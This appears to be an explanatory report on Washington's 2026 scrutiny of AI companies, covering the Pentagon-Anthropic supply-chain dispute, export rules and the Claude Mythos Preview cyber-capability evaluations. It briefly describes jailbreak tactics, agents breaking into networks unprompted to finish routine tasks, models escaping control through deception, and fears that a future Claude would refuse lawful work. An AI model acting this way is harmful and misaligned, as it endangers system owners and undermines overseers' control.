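# Washington's scrutiny of AI companies in 2026: misuse, national security and the sharing of profits

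## How Washington dealt with AI companies before the spring of 2026

The American companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models worked under light federal supervision until 2026. President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to remove rules on the industry, and for the next fourteen months the White House repealed federal requirements and tried to stop the states from writing their own. In 2026 the government changed course. It asked companies for early access to new models, ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its Claude models, and asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to delay a launch. Meanwhile, officials, members of Congress and outside critics pressed the companies about cyberattacks, weapons, military use, China, models that act without instructions, and profits.

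### Frontier models and who can use them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its day. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model responds to requests. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, and sell access. Ordinary users use a public app. Other businesses pay for a programming interface (an API) that lets their own software send requests to the model. The most restricted form of access is for "trusted partners", companies or agencies that may use a powerful model before the public can. In each case, the model's maker can monitor use, tighten the safeguards or cut the customer off. The maker of an open-weight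 model can do none of this, because anyone can download the weights and run them, and the maker cannot recall them.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around the refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that, for instance, present a request as fiction or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Many companies therefore add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A strict classifier also blocks honest users. Honest and malicious requests are hard to tell apart in computer security, where a defender and an attacker looking for the same flaw in a program may type nearly the same words.

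Government testers usually want to see a model without its safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) reports that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure what the models can do. Such testing often depends on pre-release access, which lets the government use a model before the developer gives it to others.

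### The offices involved

The Commerce Department appears in more of the 2026 cases than any other agency, because it both tests models and controls exports. An export control is a rule requiring a government licence before a technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. Under a 2018 statute, Commerce keeps the list of controlled items, issues the licences and investigates violations, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Commerce does this work through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which can also send one company a private "is-informed" letter saying it now needs a licence for a named item.

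It is less clear whether export law covers a model that foreigners only use remotely. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes the bureau's long-held position that no export occurs when a company hosts software on an American server and lets people abroad use it, provided they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. Most foreign customers of closed American models use them this way, so under that position export law would not cover much of the companies' foreign business.

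Commerce's testing arm is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST (2024), the government established the institute after President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI to develop tests and guidelines. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on 3 June 2025 (Department of Commerce, 2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in CIO Dive).

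The testing continued nonetheless. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would look into foreign influence exerted through adversaries' AI systems. Companies take part voluntarily, and NIST describes them as partners who want help evaluating their most capable models before release. NIST now calls the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with the administration's recent use of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

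The other offices need less introduction:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of services such as power and water defend their computers.
- The Treasury manages federal finances, administers sanctions and watches for threats to the financial system.
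- The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates the agencies' work on it.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on research and technology, and its director has helped to lead the administration's AI policy.

These divisions of labour are not strict. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced an export rule on chips in November 2026, but it stated in the announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

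### Repealing the Biden order

Trump inherited a policy based on an executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report to Commerce on their largest models. The order (Federal Register, 2023) set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Above that threshold, a company had to disclose its training plans, who held the weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, the reports had to include anything the company had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

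These duties required companies to report, but not to get permission before releasing a model. Still, Biden's definition of a dangerous model was broad. It covered models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control through deception, even if the company released them with safeguards.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 items and gives no reason specific to AI. Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He described existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and called for systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".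 The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials were to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered this policy. They also had 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025 and which gave CAISI much of its current work.

### Withdrawing the AI diffusion rule

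In its last week, the Biden administration had also issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies from the chip limits, set caps for about 120 countries, and barred all sales to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The control on weights was narrower, leaving out open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A further exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights to most destinations.

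On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. In its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Industry and allied governments had made similar complaints. But the administration maintained its stance towards China. On the same day, the bureau warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

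Commerce had announced a repeal of the diffusion rule without carrying it out, so for eighteen months the United States had an export control on the weights of frontier models that it had promised not to apply. After a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun a process and was telling the public how it meant to use its discretion. GAO rejected this because enforcement staff already had a blanket instruction not to enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026, the bureau formally repealed most of the rule, including its control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*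 (2026).

### The campaign against state AI laws

With the Biden measures gone, the administration turned to state AI laws. Its allies in Congress tried to block them but failed, amid criticism from both parties and some governors. *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), by the law firm DLA Piper, recounts that a draft executive order leaked on 20 November 2025 and then seemed to stall, while Congress again failed to act. Trump signed a version of the order on 11 December.

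The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives several reasons. Trump argued that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders and burden interstate commerce. He also argued that some laws force "ideological bias" into models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results". The underlying argument was that American companies could win a "race with adversaries" only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.

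A president cannot strike down a state law by executive order, so Trump relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal funding. The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the most onerous laws, and states that had them could lose part of their federal broadband funding. Even while pushing for deregulation, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

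The December order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House released on 20 March 2026 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that earlier White House documents had set out strategy, whereas this one asked Congress to legislate. The framework's central requests were that Congress create no new federal body to regulate AI and that it override state laws imposing "undue burdens". States would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, as well as control over zoning and their own use of AI. They could not regulate the development of AI or penalise a developer because someone else had used its model to break the law.

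One recommendation had a different aim. The White House asked Congress to make sure that national security agencies had the "technical capacity to understand frontier AI model capabilities" and made plans to deal with any dangers, in consultation with the developers. It did not propose requiring companies to hand over a model or wait for approval, but it conceded that frontier models could be a security matter in themselves and that existing agencies might not understand them well enough. None of the recommendations had legal force without Congress. The emphasis had changed by June, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on early government access to models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observed that the new order did not address overriding state laws.

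### Five concerns about AI companies

Misuse is harm that a person does deliberately with a model's help, such as breaking into a company's network or working towards a biological weapon. The danger depends partly on how much the model adds to what that person could already do with textbooks and a search engine, and partly on whether the safeguards hold against someone determined to get past them. A test of one doesn't measure the other, since a model may give alarming help with its classifiers switched off and very little with them on.

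A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. This concern has grown with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programmer's command line. A criminal who directs an agent to attack a hospital's computers is misusing it. An agent could also break into those computers on its own because that is the quickest way to finish a routine job. The damage may be the same, but screening customers would help only against the criminal. Preventing the agent's own break-in takes better training, closer monitoring or tighter limits on what the agent can access.

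The dispute over military control is about who decides what the armed forces may do with a commercial model. A company worried about an unrestrained state can write limits into its contract, for instance on surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defence officials worried about unaccountable companies can answer that elected governments and the law should set those limits, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations.

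Because of its rivalry with China, the government has two aims that can conflict. It wants to keep advanced chips and models away from a military competitor, which calls for restrictions. It also wants American companies to stay ahead and sell their products around the world, which was the administration's main argument against regulation. A rule that keeps a model out of Chinese hands may also slow the company that made it or send its foreign customers to a Chinese supplier.

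The distribution of gains concerns how AI's financial benefits and its costs are divided among shareholders, workers, taxpayers and households near new data centres. In March the White House wrote that workers "must benefit from AI-driven growth" and proposed training programmes, studies of how AI changes jobs, and protection for residential customers against higher electricity bills. Its proposals did not address who owns the companies. Others have proposed a public wealth fund that would hold shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens.

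## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

Military control was the first of these concerns to lead to an open dispute. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the use of the supplier's products in defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts under two statutes, winning in one and losing in the other.

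### The contract terms

Anthropic was by then an established military supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

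The terms for these customers were looser than the public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The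 company objected to the surveillance uses partly because AI made possible kinds of monitoring that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not have resolved its concern.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The operation of 3 January, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, also strained relations between the department and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports, which Anthropic submitted to the court, that the company had raised concerns with the defence contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding,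 and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use of its technology in the operation.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but insisted that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act, the statute behind Biden's reporting rules, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

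In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth dated the formal letter 3 March and Anthropic received it on 4 March, so some accounts place the designation in February and others in March.

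OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. Both OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the department's demands, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He wrote this in an internal memo, later leaked, on the day Anthropic lost its government business.

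Hegseth relied on two statutes. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry exposed the Pentagon to attack through its suppliers. The section covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. The secretary may exclude a risky supplier from contracts for those systems, which include intelligence, command and weapons systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.

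The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. A company excluded under the act can petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition there on 9 March, and on the same day challenged the section 3252 designation and the wider ban in a federal district court in San Francisco.

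The government had hardly used these powers before. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the designation normally goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. In *The Thirty-Minute Proof*, the newsletter writer seldondance mentions one precedent, an order under the 2018 act against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm. As of September 2026, Anthropic was the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

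In practice, the February announcements reached much further than either statute. The Treasury, the State Department, the federal personnel office and the housing finance regulator all moved to stop using Claude within days, although none of them buys weapons. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

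### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum written on 2 March, after the public announcement. He argued that Anthropic's terms restricted military operations beyond what the law required and so gave the company an "operational veto". He also argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a conflict, leaving the military with "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

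Democratic accountability aside, a commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will do the job. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that an essential supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned the appeals court in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

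The claim about sabotage was much weaker. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. A second declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

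Michael had also accused the company of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". This turned out to refer to a December meeting at which, by Michael's account, Anthropic said the department could call for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but it would have looked much like a veto to an officer who might need the exception in an emergency.

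### The ruling that the government had punished speech

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, blocked the measures on 26 March with a preliminary injunction. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. However, Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other AI companies by lawful means.

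On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her constitutional reasoning depended on the officials' motives. In his memorandum, Michael had attributed the rise in risk partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in his post. Yet the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years and praised the product. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, and that they had violated due process by acting before Anthropic could respond.

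Lin found that the designation also failed under section 3252. The section concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The department had not shown that it considered any milder measure. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it had come from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

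Some of the most damaging evidence was about timing. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency was already deploying it. These events are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. They fit better with the designation being a bargaining tool or a punishment, although they don't refute the narrower complaint that Anthropic's terms were unacceptable.

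Lin set aside the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on business with contractors and most of the civilian agencies' orders cutting off Anthropic. The case did not cover the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 act. In early September, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, the Milwaukee Sun reported in *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

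### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

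On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. Its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the military can't use old versions forever. It concluded that Hegseth could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse work the department considered lawful and necessary. It also held that he did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before choosing "a clean break".

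The two courts disagreed most directly about free speech. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. On due process, the majority held that urgency justified acting first and hearing Anthropic afterwards. Hegseth had considered the company's objections and rejected them on 3 June. The courts disagreed less about the statutes, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252 and was applying a broader law.

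Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 act uses "manipulate" beside terms such as "sabotage", and she read it as requiring deliberate deception. Under a broader reading, she warned, whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This seems the strongest objection to the ruling. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so under the majority's reading a developer that insists on a contractual limit has little protection beyond the secretary's restraint. The technology trade association CCIA likewise objected, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

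The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The appeals court for the western states had paused the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, and that appeal was still unresolved in October. Congress may change the law first. In late July, a defence bill for the coming year contained a ban on designating a domestic company because it declined contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

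### The June memorandum on AI suppliers

While both cases were pending, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a general policy on AI for the national security agencies. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, dates it to 5 June, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, gives 6 June. The memorandum's main purpose was to speed up AI adoption by identifying useful missions and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

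The memorandum also prohibits using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. This is less than Anthropic had asked for. The company worried that AI would make mass surveillance possible in ways that existing law does not forbid, and a ban on unlawful surveillance does not address that.

Suppliers' systems must be rigorously tested so that agencies can rely on them to be secure, available and able to work together. The government may also end contracts with suppliers that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. Klare connects this power to the Anthropic dispute and sees it as a sign that the administration is determined to stop companies from writing their own limits into military AI programmes. Ending a contract is milder than a supply-chain designation because it does not declare the supplier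 a security threat. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier on those terms.

Throughout the dispute, the Pentagon's concern was that Claude might do too little for the military. It did not try to keep the model from the public, and its complaint was not about misuse by criminals or foreign powers. Testing before release could not have settled the matter, because the two sides disagreed about who should set the limits on a model already in service. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Is a Test of Control* (2026) argued that neither had the answer "quite right". The dispute also affected how people saw the government's later actions. When Commerce restricted two Claude models in June, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that some observers suspected officials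 were singling out the same company.

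## Claude Mythos Preview and the fear of AI-run cyberattacks

On 7 April 2026, a month after suing the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. The model alarmed other parts of the government. Within weeks, officials who had spent a year opposing federal oversight of AI were discussing whether to examine new models before release.

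### The announcement

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to crash a machine, steal data or take control. An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the program's developers do not yet know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

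Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. According to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic never explicitly trained it to hack, and its hacking skills came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Other developers were pursuing the same improvements, so they were likely to develop similar models.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use Mythos Preview to search their own systems for flaws. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to sell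 equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

### How capable the model was

Anthropic's most striking result came from a test in which its researchers asked models to write working exploits for known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and no higher. The gap was narrower on CyberGym, a benchmark built from real software flaws, where *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives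 scores of 83.1 per cent for Mythos Preview and 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6.

In April, outsiders could check little of the claim about thousands of zero-days, because developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases. This suggests that most of the reports were sound, although the sample was small and Anthropic was paying the reviewers.

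The best independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second simulation involving industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts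 and the second in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

AISI's simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no human defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. But many hospitals, schools and local authorities probably have weakly defended systems like those it described.

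Some security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a competing security company, tested small, cheap open-weight models on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that they "recovered much of the same analysis". But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that the small models had a great deal of help, including being told which parts of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. Mythos Preview had started with whole programs. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* treated the replications as evidence of a much narrower gap in finding flaws, but noted that Mythos might still be better at building exploits. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), that ability had worried Anthropic most and was a main reason for the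 restricted release.

A first Mythos scan of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, found one low-severity vulnerability. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools. But curl is an unusually hard target. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg attributed its condition to "relentless work and attention to details", which most software does not get. The curl team evidently still saw value in such scans, since in October it signed up for a standalone Anthropic service that checks open-source projects for flaws, as Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

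The sceptics were probably right that other models could find many of the same flaws. This made Mythos Preview less exceptional but did not reduce the danger, because attackers could use those models too.

### Why the order of access matters

If attackers and defenders get a powerful model on the same day, the attackers can act sooner. Both begin by finding a flaw, but defenders must then write a patch, test it, distribute it and wait for users to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has not yet fixed.

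Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage eventually, but think attackers could have it in the short term if AI companies release models like Mythos Preview carelessly. They compare Mythos Preview to fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers also worried security experts at first, and are now a standard defensive tool. The independent developer Simon Willison, who often writes about language models, agreed that industry needed time to prepare, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

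The head start was short. By early May, testing suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI had also chosen to control access differently, by offering one version of a model widely, with strong safeguards, and a more permissive version to vetted defenders. Chris Lehane, its global affairs chief, argued that this would bring advanced tools to organisations such as local water utilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI also began briefing the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

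Anthropic first gave the model to companies whose software is widely used, so that one patch could protect millions of customers. This did less for a small utility with its own software. OpenAI's approach reached more defenders but depended on the public version's safeguards withstanding jailbreaks. In April, unauthorised people got into Mythos through an outside vendor despite Anthropic's short list of users, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. By October, Anthropic was using a broader system with three tiers of access, for which security professionals could apply.

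Whichever approach a company chose, it decided which banks, utilities and governments could protect themselves first. Federal officials soon wanted to influence that decision.

### Washington's response in April

Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos Preview before announcing it, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security firms. Vance and Bessent asked how secure the companies' models were and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters's *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cited CNBC. Vance had told a Paris summit in 2025 that the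 future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of some of the largest American banks to the Treasury. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. The two officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to prepare their defences. People familiar with the meeting took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

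White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision and had not made a release conditional on officials' approval. Both accounts may be partly true, but Hassett implied that the government already had a role in deciding when the public could use a model.

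Relations between Anthropic and the White House improved for a while. Amodei met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent on 17 April as the administration sought wider access to Mythos. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). The NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in government software, despite the Pentagon's designation.

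At the end of April the administration went further and opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that had access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons, security and computing capacity. Officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the new users and federal agencies at once. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing the additions with the government, as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The company did not say whether it would challenge the administration's authority to limit who used the model. It was still fighting the Pentagon in court and had good reason to avoid a second confrontation.

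### The vetting plan and the CAISI agreements

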